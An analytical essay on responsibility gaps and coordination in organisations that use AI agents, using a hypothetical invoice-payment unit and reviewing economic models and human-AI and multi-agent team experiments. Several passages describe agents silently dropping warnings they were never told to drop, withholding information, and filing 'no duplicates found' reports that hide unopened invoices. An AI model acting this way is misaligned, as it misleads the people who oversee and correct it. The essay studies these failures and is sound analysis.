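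A machine that keeps learning while it works breaks this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and no operator had told the lift to stay away. The error is not a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. If nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, there is a responsibility gap.

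Matthias thought that human supervision, the obvious remedy, was impossible where the machine has more information than the supervisor or works too fast to follow. Supervision can also defeat the purpose of using the machine. One of the systems Matthias discussed diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist, and those places would not need the system if they had an expert to supervise it. The payments company has a milder version of this problem, because it bought the agents so that the manager would not have to read every invoice.

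A small change to the example would produce the kind of gap Matthias had in mind. Suppose the matching agent does look for duplicates and keeps notes on its work. The clerk correctly overrules its first twenty warnings about one supplier, which sends many similar invoices. The agent concludes from its notes that warnings about this supplier are a waste of time and stops giving them, though nobody told it to. When a real duplicate then arrives, the agent gives no warning.

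### Is the gap any wider than in other organisations?

One reply to Matthias is that organisations have always relied on people whose actions they cannot fully predict. A finance director cannot foresee everything a new clerk will do, and people learn on the job in ways their employers never intended. Yet companies still hold people to account, partly by making superiors answer for how they select, train and supervise staff. Some philosophers even think AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because so many people contribute to each harm.

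In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) support part of this reply. They argue that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from choices people made. If an agent deletes a company's database, somebody gave it permission to delete databases and somebody else authorised its use. The same applies to the matching agent's notes, since a person decided that it could change its own warnings.

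Another version of the reply holds the organisation itself responsible. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* describes the widespread philosophical view that some groups are agents in their own right. The British state and its National Health Service, for instance, can pursue their own goals, and people can sometimes fairly blame them even when the blame their individual members deserve adds up to less than the wrong warrants. On this view, the payments company is responsible for the double payment whether or not any employee is.

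The comparison with ordinary organisations becomes weaker when agents direct other agents. In a human hierarchy, every level contains somebody who can be at fault. If a director tells a supervisor to pay each invoice only once and the supervisor forgets to pass this on, the supervisor is to blame. If an orchestrator replaces the supervisor and omits the same instruction, the nearest responsible person is whoever set up the orchestrator, perhaps a year earlier and in another company. With three such levels, that person may know nothing about invoices.

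SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) mentions a framework in the journal *Digital Society* that describes a "responsibility cascade", in which each further step that agents carry out leaves less moral responsibility for anyone to bear. The idea fits blame better than accountability. Each extra step may weaken the case for blaming any one person, but a company owes its supplier and its auditors the same explanation however many steps the agents carried out.

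A company remains responsible for what a long chain of agents does, as long as all the agents belong to it. If a supplier's billing agent and a customer's payment agent together cause a loss, no single organisation is responsible for both agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. It adds that present systems lack verifiable identities and reliable authentication, so it may be unclear on whose behalf an agent acted.

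### Tracking and tracing

Others reply that designers can prevent the gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed their account for weapons and extended it to self-driving cars. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. In their view, a person need not approve each action, but just being "in the loop" is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has very little control.

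Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, asking what the system would do if the facts were different. Their example is a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it was given, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

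The matching agent fails in the same way. The manager pays an invoice because the company owes the money, whereas the agent checks that an order exists. When an order exists, the company nearly always owes the money, so the agent's record may look excellent. But if the company had already paid, the agent would still have approved the match.

Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a responsibility gap can arise even when everyone means well. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

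The engineer and the manager could easily be in this position. The engineer knows the matching agent ignores earlier payments but assumes the manager checks for them. The manager expects to answer for mistakes but assumes the agent has looked for duplicates. A one-page list of what the agent does not check would help, provided the manager reads it and can get the agent changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also let the company change the agent's surroundings instead of the agent. They suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. A company could similarly accept invoices only by e-mail.

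Tracking and tracing are both harder to achieve once an orchestrator writes the instructions. Suppose the manager tells the orchestrator to clear the backlog by Friday without paying anything twice, and the orchestrator tells the matching agent to match all open invoices by Thursday. The new instruction keeps a deadline but omits the warning about double payment, so the unit no longer tracks the manager's reasons. Tracing is also harder because the orchestrator wrote the instruction this morning and no person has read it.

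Tracing can still work if somebody understands the limits that the orchestrator cannot exceed. A register that rejects a second invoice for the same order, and that no agent can alter, would stop the double payment whatever the orchestrator told the other agents. One person can understand such a register and answer for it, but it only stops errors that somebody anticipated. For other errors, a company needs at least a record of which agent instructed which. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that such records make it possible to estimate each party's contribution to a failure while the work is still going on. But contribution alone does not decide who is responsible. In the paper's example of an agent navigating websites, the end user's share of responsibility is negligible unless the user authorised the action or knew of the risk, which is nearly the reverse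 of how terms of service assign it.

### The moral crumple zone

Companies often try to close the gap more simply, by naming one person as the agent's owner. This can put the blame on someone who does not deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage, and found that people may blame a human who had limited control over the system. The newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* quotes Elish as saying that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

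The person named as responsible is likely to work near the output, because a signature is useful there. The payments manager is an obvious choice, although the manager did not choose the four fields in the record, cannot read the matching agent's instructions and has no budget for changing the agent. After the double payment, the finance director already has someone to hold responsible and may stop investigating. If so, the engineer, the vendor and whoever divided up the work never have to explain their part, and the missing check may never be added.

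SmarterArticles reports that a September 2026 panel article by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group advised organisations both to name an accountable human for every decision and to govern the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles objects that naming someone is much easier than governing a system well, so many companies will probably do only the first.

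The same essay describes interviews by Lee, Mutlu and Lee with 16 American workers who used AI in their jobs. In some jobs the system made the decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. The interviews show that a worker can be answerable for a decision without any power over it, but they don't show how common this is, because the researchers chose contrasting cases.

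Naming an owner is better than naming nobody if the owner's powers match the duty. Someone with no power to prevent harm can only take the blame for it. An owner can prevent harm if they can see what the agents did, stop them, have their instructions changed, and refuse the role when they don't have enough time for it.

### Approval without information

The payments manager's one power is to refuse a payment. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why such a power may give little control. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each decide how much effort to put into finding out which project is best. A superior who finds out chooses the project. One who doesn't usually accepts the subordinate's proposal, because the subordinate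 knows more and choosing without that knowledge could be disastrous. The superior has formal authority in both cases, but in the second the subordinate has real authority.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the manager examines 10% of payments closely enough to judge them and that the agents have the information they need on 90%. If these are independent, the agents have real authority over 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of payments. This share grows if the manager supervises more agents, because each payment then gets less of the manager's attention.

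For another 9% of payments, neither side has enough information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens in that case, because an uninformed subordinate has nothing to propose. AI agents may act anyway. The matching agent had no information on whether the company had already paid, but the drafting agent still prepared the payment.

A manager who lacks the information to judge payment drafts may also be right to approve them all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one draft in 500 is wrong and approving it costs the company $2,000, while holding back a correct payment costs $20 in late fees and staff time. Blindly approving a draft then costs $4 on average, while refusing it costs almost $20. The manager should therefore approve every draft, even though this means that the approval step will catch no errors.

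Refusing is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds about 1%, because 1% of $2,000 is $20. The manager therefore needs only a sign that an error is about five times as likely as usual, not proof. A note on the draft that the order already has an invoice attached would be more than enough.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) makes a related argument about software companies, where agents write code, automated tests check some of its properties and people approve the result. If the reviewers' time is fixed, more automation widens the gap between approving something and understanding it. The paper recommends making people responsible for batches of decisions or for the whole system, instead of for each decision. The payments manager might then answer for the monthly error rate and use the time saved to examine twenty payments thoroughly. This would suit recurring errors but do little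 about a single enormous payment, which would still need its own proper check.

### Sharing the reward and the blame

Even members with enough information may not use it if they share the consequences with others. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose a team has two members who choose how much effort to make, a₁ and a₂. Nobody can observe either effort separately, only the total output:

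output = a₁ + a₂

An effort of a costs a member a²/2, so each additional bit of effort costs more than the last. The team does best when each member chooses an effort of 1, where a little more effort would cost as much as it produces. Output is then 2, the two members' costs are ½ each, and the surplus is 1.

If the members split the output equally, however, each bears the whole cost of their own effort but receives only half of what it produces, so each stops at an effort of ½. Output falls to 1, the costs are ⅛ each, and the surplus is 0.75. Neither member is lazy or dishonest, and each would gain if both worked harder.

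A different split doesn't solve the problem. A member chooses an effort of 1 only if they receive everything their additional effort produces, and two members cannot both receive all of any additional output. The problem gets worse as the team grows. With n members and equal shares, each chooses an effort of 1/n, so total output stays at 1 however many people join. A team of five produces a surplus of 0.9 instead of a possible 2.5.

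Holmström's solution needs an outsider, here the company, that can keep the money if output falls short. The company pays each member 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. A member who expects the other to make an effort of 1 will do the same, because this earns 1 at a cost of ½, while anything less earns nothing. The scheme is fragile because a member who expects the other to do nothing should also do nothing.

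Now suppose that the second member is a machine. It has no use for money, so its contribution does not depend on its share of the reward. The company can therefore let the person keep everything they add, and the person will choose an effort of 1.

But the machine's contribution comes from people, such as the engineer who sets it up. If a₂ stands for the engineer's effort and the engineer receives no share of the output, a₂ is zero. The manager, who receives everything, still chooses an effort of 1. Output is 1, the cost of effort is 0.5 and the surplus is 0.5, less than two people achieve with equal shares. Real engineers have salaries and professional pride, so few would do nothing, but the calculation shows why a company should also consider the incentives of people who are not visibly in the team.

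Holmström's penalty also works differently with a machine in the team. If the agent contributes only 0.8, the person must make an effort of 1.2 to reach the target. That costs 0.72, so it is still worth doing for a payment of 1. If the agent contributes 0.5, the required effort of 1.5 costs more than the payment, so the person gives up. A shared penalty makes people cover for a machine's failures until the failures become too large, and then they stop trying. The threat has no effect on the agent. Developers can retrain or reinstruct it after a failure, but someone must have a reason to ask them to.

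### When a second reviewer makes things worse

A company that discovers a double payment may well add another approver. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors. Two reviewers who each catch 60% independently would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and catch 84%.

The second reviewer also gives the first a reason to relax. When someone else is catching 60% of errors, 60% of what the first reviewer finds would have been caught anyway, and if an error gets through, the two share the blame. If both relax until they catch only 35% each, they miss 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% and together catch about 58%. The company now pays two people to find slightly fewer errors than one did. The second check adds nothing once each reviewer's catch rate falls to about 37%, though experiments would have to test whether real reviewers relax that much.

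A software checker's catch rate does not fall because a person is also checking. If the software alone catches 60% of errors, the pair will catch at least 60%, even if the person hardly looks. If the person catches only 10%, the pair will catch 64%, provided that their misses are independent. However, the overall rate does not show whether different errors are getting through. If the software only checks that an order exists and the person has stopped comparing payments, every duplicate payment now reaches the bank, including those the person used to catch.

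## Experiments with people and machines on the same team

Researchers have mostly tested mixed teams of one person and one AI system. Hughes and Habli searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and found 53 that reported an experiment involving an AI system. These papers contained 58 team line-ups, 34 of which were such pairs. The rest had either several people with one AI system or one person with several AI systems. None of the papers tested a team like the payments unit, which has two people and three agents.

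### Five types of team

Hughes and Habli classified the studies by how team members' work depended on each other, whether members could swap roles, who led, and how messages travelled. Five combinations of these features occurred at least three times.

| Type | Studies | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | Sequential | Different | One leader | The AI suggests what a picture shows and the person decides |
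| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Intensive | Different | Shared | A pilot, a navigator and a photographer take reconnaissance pictures |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Different | One leader | Two cooks in a video game each control part of the kitchen |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Interchangeable | Shared | Two players in a video game try to score goals |
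| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | Intensive | Interchangeable | Shared | Several people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz |

Messages travel up and down a hierarchy in the two types with a single leader, and freely among all members in the other three. Another 12 studies did not fit any of the five types.

An AI assistant and a paired-equanimity team both consist of one person and one machine, but they differ in all four features. A finding about how two players pass the lead back and forth is of little use for a team in which one person always decides. The two types with a single leader also differ from each other. With an AI assistant, the person could do the whole task alone and can therefore check the machine's answer. In a forced-dependency team, each side has information or abilities that the other lacks, so the person may have nothing to check the answer against. Hughes and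 Habli therefore warn against reviews that average results across all "human-AI teams".

The payments manager and the drafting agent resemble the AI-assistant type, so findings about how people weigh a machine's advice could plausibly apply to the approval gate. The clerk and the reading agent do pooled work, and none of the studies had pooled interdependence, although the double payment began where this kind of work is combined. No study had a team led by a manager from outside it, which is common in companies. Machines advised people in 32 studies but managed them in only two, so there is little evidence on what happens when an orchestrator gives orders.

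Only one of the two researchers coded the studies for the classification, and the search missed work that uses other terms, such as "human-autonomy team". Some of the studies may not concern teams. The usual definitions require a machine to be more than a tool and to contribute abilities that the people lack. Hughes and Habli calculate that these requirements would exclude 25 of the 54 studies.

### A crew of three

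Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and colleagues ran some of the best-known experiments on teams of more than two. Each crew of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route, the pilot controlled speed and altitude, and the photographer operated the camera. Each target required a particular speed and altitude, so the three had to exchange information before every photograph.

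In an experiment published in 2018, researchers compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each. The navigator and photographer were always ordinary participants, while the pilot was a computer program that communicated by text, a novice, or an experimenter who knew the task well. Crews with the program did as well over a whole mission as crews with a novice pilot, but they processed individual targets less efficiently. Crews with the experimenter did better than both on most measures.

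The program was a full crew member with a role nobody else could fill, and the researchers measured coordination directly from the messages members sent. Only the pilot differed between groups, so the results show how much one member can affect a crew. A current language model would communicate more easily than this program, but it might still not offer information until asked. With only ten crews per group, the study may have missed modest differences.

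In *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (2021), McNeese and colleagues later varied the number of machines in teams of three that sent emergency services to simulated incidents. Mixed teams scored higher than all-human teams, and all-machine teams scored highest. Yet people in mixed teams reported much less shared understanding than those in all-human teams. A questionnaire about how well a team works together is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the team achieves.

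Few other simulators have been used for so long. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, report that researchers have used most simulators only once or twice. This makes results hard to compare. For example, one group used a shooting game to study how a machine can regain a person's trust, and another studied trust in a search-and-rescue task. If their findings differ, the cause could be the machine's behaviour or simply the task. Verhagen and colleagues also find that research is still lacking on teams with several people and several machines, and on teams with machines as leaders.

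### Better than the person, worse than the machine

The largest body of evidence addresses the simpler question of whether a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. These yielded 370 effect sizes, which express differences in standard deviations so that researchers can compare different tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

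Two of their examples help to explain this. In one experiment, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Suppose that a person follows the AI on a share s of the reviews and relies on their own judgement for the rest, with no idea of when the AI is wrong. The expected accuracy is then

accuracy = s × 73% + (1 − s) × 55%

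This equals 69% if s is about 0.78. People who followed the AI on roughly four reviews in five, chosen at random, would have done as well as the real participants. The advice helped the participants, but when they ignored it, they usually made things worse.

In the other example, participants identified birds in photographs. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Choosing at random between their answers would have given an accuracy between 73% and 81%, so the participants must have known something about when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across the experiments, with combinations improving performance where people were better than the AI and reducing it where the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when a machine has got it wrong.

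Combining people and machines lowered performance when the task was to make a decision. Results were significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image. One likely reason is that people and machines can divide up the parts of a creative task, whereas in most of the decision tasks both answered the same question and the person had to choose between the answers. However, there was less evidence on creative tasks, and the average gain was so uncertain that there may have been none. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, adds that performance may also suffer over time as people who rely on a machine lose the skills they need to correct it.

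These experiments date from before companies used agents based on language models. In nearly all of them, the machine gave advice and a person decided, so they apply most directly to approval gates. If the agents are better than the manager at judging payments, the manager's changes may lower accuracy on average. A company might still want a manager there so that someone can answer for mistakes, which the meta-analysis doesn't measure.

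### An agent that can edit the work

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied a machine that did part of the work itself. In October 2024, they had 2,234 people in the United States make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired 1,258 people with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other 976 with another person. Partners had 40 minutes and a shared screen on which both could write text, select or generate images, and chat. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to act or wait, so the agent could start working without a request from its partner. The agent was functionally a member of the team because it could do everything its human partner could except submit the finished ad, a restriction that worked as a small approval gate.

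People with an agent each submitted 50% more ads than people with a human partner. A human pair still submitted more in total, with eight ads for every six from a person with an agent, so the agent was only a partial substitute for a colleague. No one in Ju and Aral's experiment worked alone, so it is unclear how much of the per-person increase came from the agent's help and how much from not having to agree with another person.

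A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a scale of one to seven. They rated the text from teams with an agent 0.32 points higher and the images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, which displayed them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team had about the same click rate and cost per click. Each additional point for text was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, but the difference in text ratings between the teams was too small for this to show in the totals.

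The ads that people made with an agent were also more alike. This matters little to a single pair, but more to a company that runs twenty such pairs and hopes for twenty different ideas. The pairs would be coordinated only by pooling their results, and some of their work would be redundant without anyone in the pairs noticing.

Ju and Aral tracked how the partners worked together through 182,607 messages and almost 1.9 million text edits. People with an agent sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. A larger share of their messages concerned the task, while human pairs sent a larger share about getting along ("Sorry for the delay! Had to grab coffee"). The agent wrote 58% of the text on average, compared with the 50% that a partner in a human pair writes on average by definition. Ju and Aral call this delegation, but they measure only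 the partner's share of the characters, which would also rise if the agent wrote a headline before the person had decided who should write it.

Ju and Aral also conclude that the best way to communicate depends on the partner. In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of friendly and emotional messages submitted more ads, while people working with an agent did better when more of their messages concerned the task. The evidence for this benefit with agents is weak for the number of ads. The coefficients imply that a person who wrote only about the task submitted about half an ad more than one who never did (−4.19 + 4.69 = 0.50). The link with quality is stronger, at about a third of a point for the text. But they did not assign people a style of communication, and people who are used to AI may both write more directly and make better ads.

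Of the participants paired with an agent, 94.5% realised that their partner was a machine, although nobody had told them. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the agent's behaviour from the effects of knowing it was a machine.

### A chatbot for product developers

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, reports an experiment with experienced employees working on their company's own problems. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble joined one-day online workshops to develop ideas for new products, packaging or marketing. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, which is how the company normally starts such projects. Experts then rated the quality of each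 proposal without knowing how it had been produced.

Compared with proposals by people who worked alone without AI, those by pairs without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better, those by individuals with AI were 0.37 better, and those by pairs with AI were 0.39 better. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and a human partner added almost nothing to the average once AI was available. Pairs with AI did better than pairs without it by about 0.15 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

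About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI were among the best tenth, compared with roughly 8% from individuals with AI and 6% from individuals without it. The difference between pairs and individuals with AI just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a company should be careful about reorganising its teams based on this result.

The AI was a tool, despite the paper's title. It was a chat program based on GPT-4 that replied when somebody typed a question, and it could not join the video call or change the proposal by itself. The researchers recorded the prompts and transcribed the pairs' conversations, but they did not measure coordination as an outcome. They did find indirect signs of it. Proposals from pairs without AI tended to be either technical or commercial, as if one partner had prevailed, while those from pairs with AI were more evenly spread between the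 two. Individuals with AI also wrote more balanced proposals, whichever department they came from.

The AI let one person cover both sides of a join between modules, which normally takes two people and a meeting. Managers at the company had complained that it was hard to find time for such meetings, so the saving matters. But a chatbot can supply only what it learned in training or what somebody types in. It might tell an engineer how shoppers usually choose razors, but not that the sales team promised a retailer a different design last week. The workshop gave the partners no private information of this kind, so it did not test what a company loses when it removes a join that carries such information.

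People without AI were also better at choosing among their own ideas. Everyone wrote down five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked the idea that experts rated highest about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. People with AI still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better on average. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have praised whatever people showed it, or that people know ideas less well when a machine has helped to write them. If the second explanation is right, any team in which agents draft and people select may have the same problem.

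A laboratory study that the same paper cites found that team performance fell when a machine joined, even though the machine was better at the task than people, because trust and coordination suffered. This is compatible with the chatbot result, since the laboratory machine took part in the joint work and the chatbot only responded to questions.

### A protocol for using AI together

A manager whose teams coordinate badly around AI might want to prescribe how they use it. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The researchers all work for Microsoft, and every participant could use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The employees worked in 194 pairs, and each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company.

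Half of the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to meet in a video call, then discuss the plan aloud while the software produced a transcript, and finally have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Copilot was a tool for both groups, but the required steps fixed when it was used and made the transcript its interface.

The plans from pairs with the protocol scored 10.7 points out of 22 on average, and the other pairs' plans scored 15.6. Of the 97 pairs with the protocol, 71 submitted a plan, compared with 93 of 97 in the other group.

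Several features of the experiment could have exaggerated the difference. A language model graded the plans and tended to favour long ones, and pairs without the protocol wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for pairs with it. The pairs that failed to submit anything may also have differed from the rest. Correcting for either problem alone still leaves a gap of about 3.3 points. The more serious weakness is that every pair without the protocol worked in the morning and every pair with it worked in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that, to explain the whole gap, the effect of tiredness would have to be about three times the largest that psychologists have measured. But other things also change over a day. The video connections, for example, might have been worse in the afternoon.

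Many pairs never carried out the protocol, often because they could not connect. Of the 165 people in the protocol group who described what they had done, 77 could not meet their partner, 51 met but did not use Copilot together, and only 37 followed the protocol. Among the pairs that submitted a plan, those that followed the protocol scored 12.5 and those that never met scored 12.3. Talking first and letting Copilot draft can't have lowered the scores of the pairs that never met, because they did neither. They may have lost time trying to connect, or something else about the afternoon may have lowered everyone's scores.

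The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using AI jointly. It is better evidence that a coordination rule is risky if work stops whenever one step fails. When a call dropped, a pair without the protocol could carry on, but a pair with it had no approved way to continue. A payments unit would have the same problem if its agents had to wait for a clerk who was off sick.

Farach and colleagues varied the method of coordination but measured coordination only through questionnaires. The two groups gave similar answers about how productive they had felt and how smoothly they had worked together, even though their plans differed so much. As in the emergency simulation, people's impressions of their teamwork did not match its results.

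### Testing larger teams

Researchers have stayed with pairs partly because experiments with larger teams are laborious to build. Someone has to write software that brings the participants together at the same time, lets people and agents edit the same document, and records who did what. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a platform that does this from a single configuration file. The file can specify any number of people and agents, who may talk to whom, who may edit what, which model each agent uses, and when it acts. Other researchers can read the file and run the same experiment, which might reduce the need for the one-off simulators that Verhagen and colleagues complain about.

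A researcher could use such a platform to study the double payment. Each team might have two people and several agents, all with separate roles. It would receive a series of invoices that includes one duplicate. Half of the teams would get a record with four fields, and the other half would get a record with a fifth field for the supplier's invoice number. The researcher could see how often each group paid twice, and use the log to find out who had the information that would have prevented the second payment. Another version could add an orchestrator and test whether the manager still notices the duplicate.

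All the studies that Ju and Aral have reported from the platform so far involve pairs. Besides the advertising experiment, they include one that varied the agent's personality and one in which 2,500 people negotiated in pairs with live help from AI. The platform also seems better suited to conversation than to a chain of agents. The triggers they describe start an agent when a person joins a chat or when a certain number of messages have appeared. An experiment in which one agent passes a record to another without sending a chat message would probably need additional software. Ju and Aral founded the company that runs Pairit, and they say it is not yet clear whether other laboratories will adopt it.

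### Time, stakes and changing members

Participants in the three field experiments worked together for between half an hour and a day, which is too short for rare failures to appear by themselves. If one invoice in a thousand arrives twice and a team processes 50 invoices in a session, the chance that it receives a duplicate is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. An experiment with 100 teams would contain about five such cases, too few to compare two designs. Researchers can plant duplicates, but participants who see several in an hour may start looking for them, which the manager of a real payments unit has little reason to do.

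A day is also too short for people to learn much about each other or about a machine. Most pairs at Procter & Gamble were strangers. Participants had little experience with chatbots, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues think practised users might gain more. Some of the enthusiasm they recorded could equally wear off, or people could check the machine's work less after a few months without a serious mistake.

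The stakes were also low. Ju and Aral offered prizes of $100 for the best ads, and Procter & Gamble promised to show the best proposals to senior managers. Participants had little to lose from bad work, and nobody had to explain a failure to someone who could punish them for it. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about how accountability affects a team. Ju and Aral expect their own findings to apply less well where mistakes are costly and cannot be undone, such as when money has left a bank account.

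Changing membership is the hardest of the three to study with these methods, because researchers usually remove it from the data. In the advertising experiment, Ju and Aral excluded the whole session when one person dropped out of a human pair, which removed 83 sessions, or 14% of human pairs. At Procter & Gamble, if one partner failed to turn up, the other worked alone. Both decisions make the comparison cleaner, but they leave out the moments when someone has to take over another member's unfinished work.

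Machines can be replaced too. Participants in the July workshop at Procter & Gamble used GPT-4o, a newer model than the one used in the earlier workshops, and the results were similar. But each pair worked with only one version, so no one had to adjust to a change in the model's behavior in the middle of a project.

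## Experiments with teams made of machines

Researchers can run a team made up only of agents thousands of times because they do not have to recruit or schedule people. This has let them test layouts that experiments with people have rarely covered, such as an orchestrator that gives orders to several agents.

### From one request to one answer

Suppose the finance director asks an orchestrator whether the company paid any of its 400 suppliers twice last year. The orchestrator splits the alphabetical list among four agents and writes an instruction for each. Each agent works in its own context, which is all the text a language model can take into account at a given moment. This context contains the agent's instruction and whatever it has looked up, but nothing the other three have found. When an agent finishes, it returns a short summary. The orchestrator or a separate checking agent compares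 the summaries with the instructions, and the orchestrator merges the summaries into one report.

Dividing the work can hide the answer. If invoices are divided by supplier name and a supplier called Archer changed its name to Zenith in June, its invoices go to two different agents, and neither sees both copies of a duplicate invoice. Some teams fail before any work begins. *MASLab* (2025), a comparison of methods for running agent teams, examined a team in which one agent had to list, in a fixed format, the other agents to recruit. With a small language model, formatting errors caused 57% of the failures on a mathematics test. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, and stronger models probably make such errors less often.

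Agents working separately may interpret the request differently. One might take "paid twice" to mean two payments with the same invoice number, and another, two payments of the same amount. A single agent could also choose the wrong meaning, but it would be more likely to apply the same one to all 400 suppliers.

Information can disappear when agents report their results. An agent that could not open twelve invoices might report that it found no duplicates, which is true but misleading. A checker that tests only whether the report covers all 400 suppliers would accept it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a chain of agents that estimated the probability of an event. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

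Merging is difficult when the agents disagree. In another case from that paper, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. An orchestrator that receives only the final consensus cannot tell that the agents disagreed.

### Fourteen ways to fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of agent teams at work. The teams ran on seven software frameworks and failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, depending on the framework. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure by studying 150 records closely, then used a language model to label failures in the full collection.

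The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories. Problems with system design made up 44% of the failures. For example, agents ignored their instructions, repeated steps or continued when they should have stopped. Another 32% arose between agents, which withheld information, ignored what others had told them or did not ask when something was unclear. The remaining 24% were verification failures, in which a team stopped too early or checked its work badly.

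In one example, an agent operating a phone app knew what form the username had to take but did not tell the supervising agent, so the login failed. In another, a team wrote a chess program that did not follow the rules of chess, and approved it after superficial checks, such as whether the code would compile. Both failures would be familiar in an office, and both happened where one agent's work depended on another's. Nothing ensured that the phone agent shared what it knew or that the chess team's reviewer checked the program against the rules.

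Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company. Describing each agent's role more clearly raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a check of the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6. Many tasks still failed, and the researchers concluded that fixing most failures takes more than better instructions.

The failure rates come from older models, such as GPT-4o, and should not be read as rates for current systems. The categories may last longer, but they have a weakness. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its own classification covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so researchers cannot tell how often the same behaviour does no harm. Agents may, for example, routinely withhold information but fail only when the missing information affects the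 answer.

### Teams against a single agent

A single agent might have failed as often as a team did, so a high failure rate does not show that the team was a bad idea. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams with single agents across 260 configurations, each combining a model, a layout and a test. They used nine models: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5; Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. All three companies have since released stronger models.

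The experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents did not communicate, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had an orchestrator, but its agents also sent some messages directly to one another. The table shows the relative difference in performance between two of these kinds of team and a single agent.

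| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching facts on the web | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Administering a computer by typed commands | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Analysing companies' finances | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Planning steps in the game Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |
| Routine office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |

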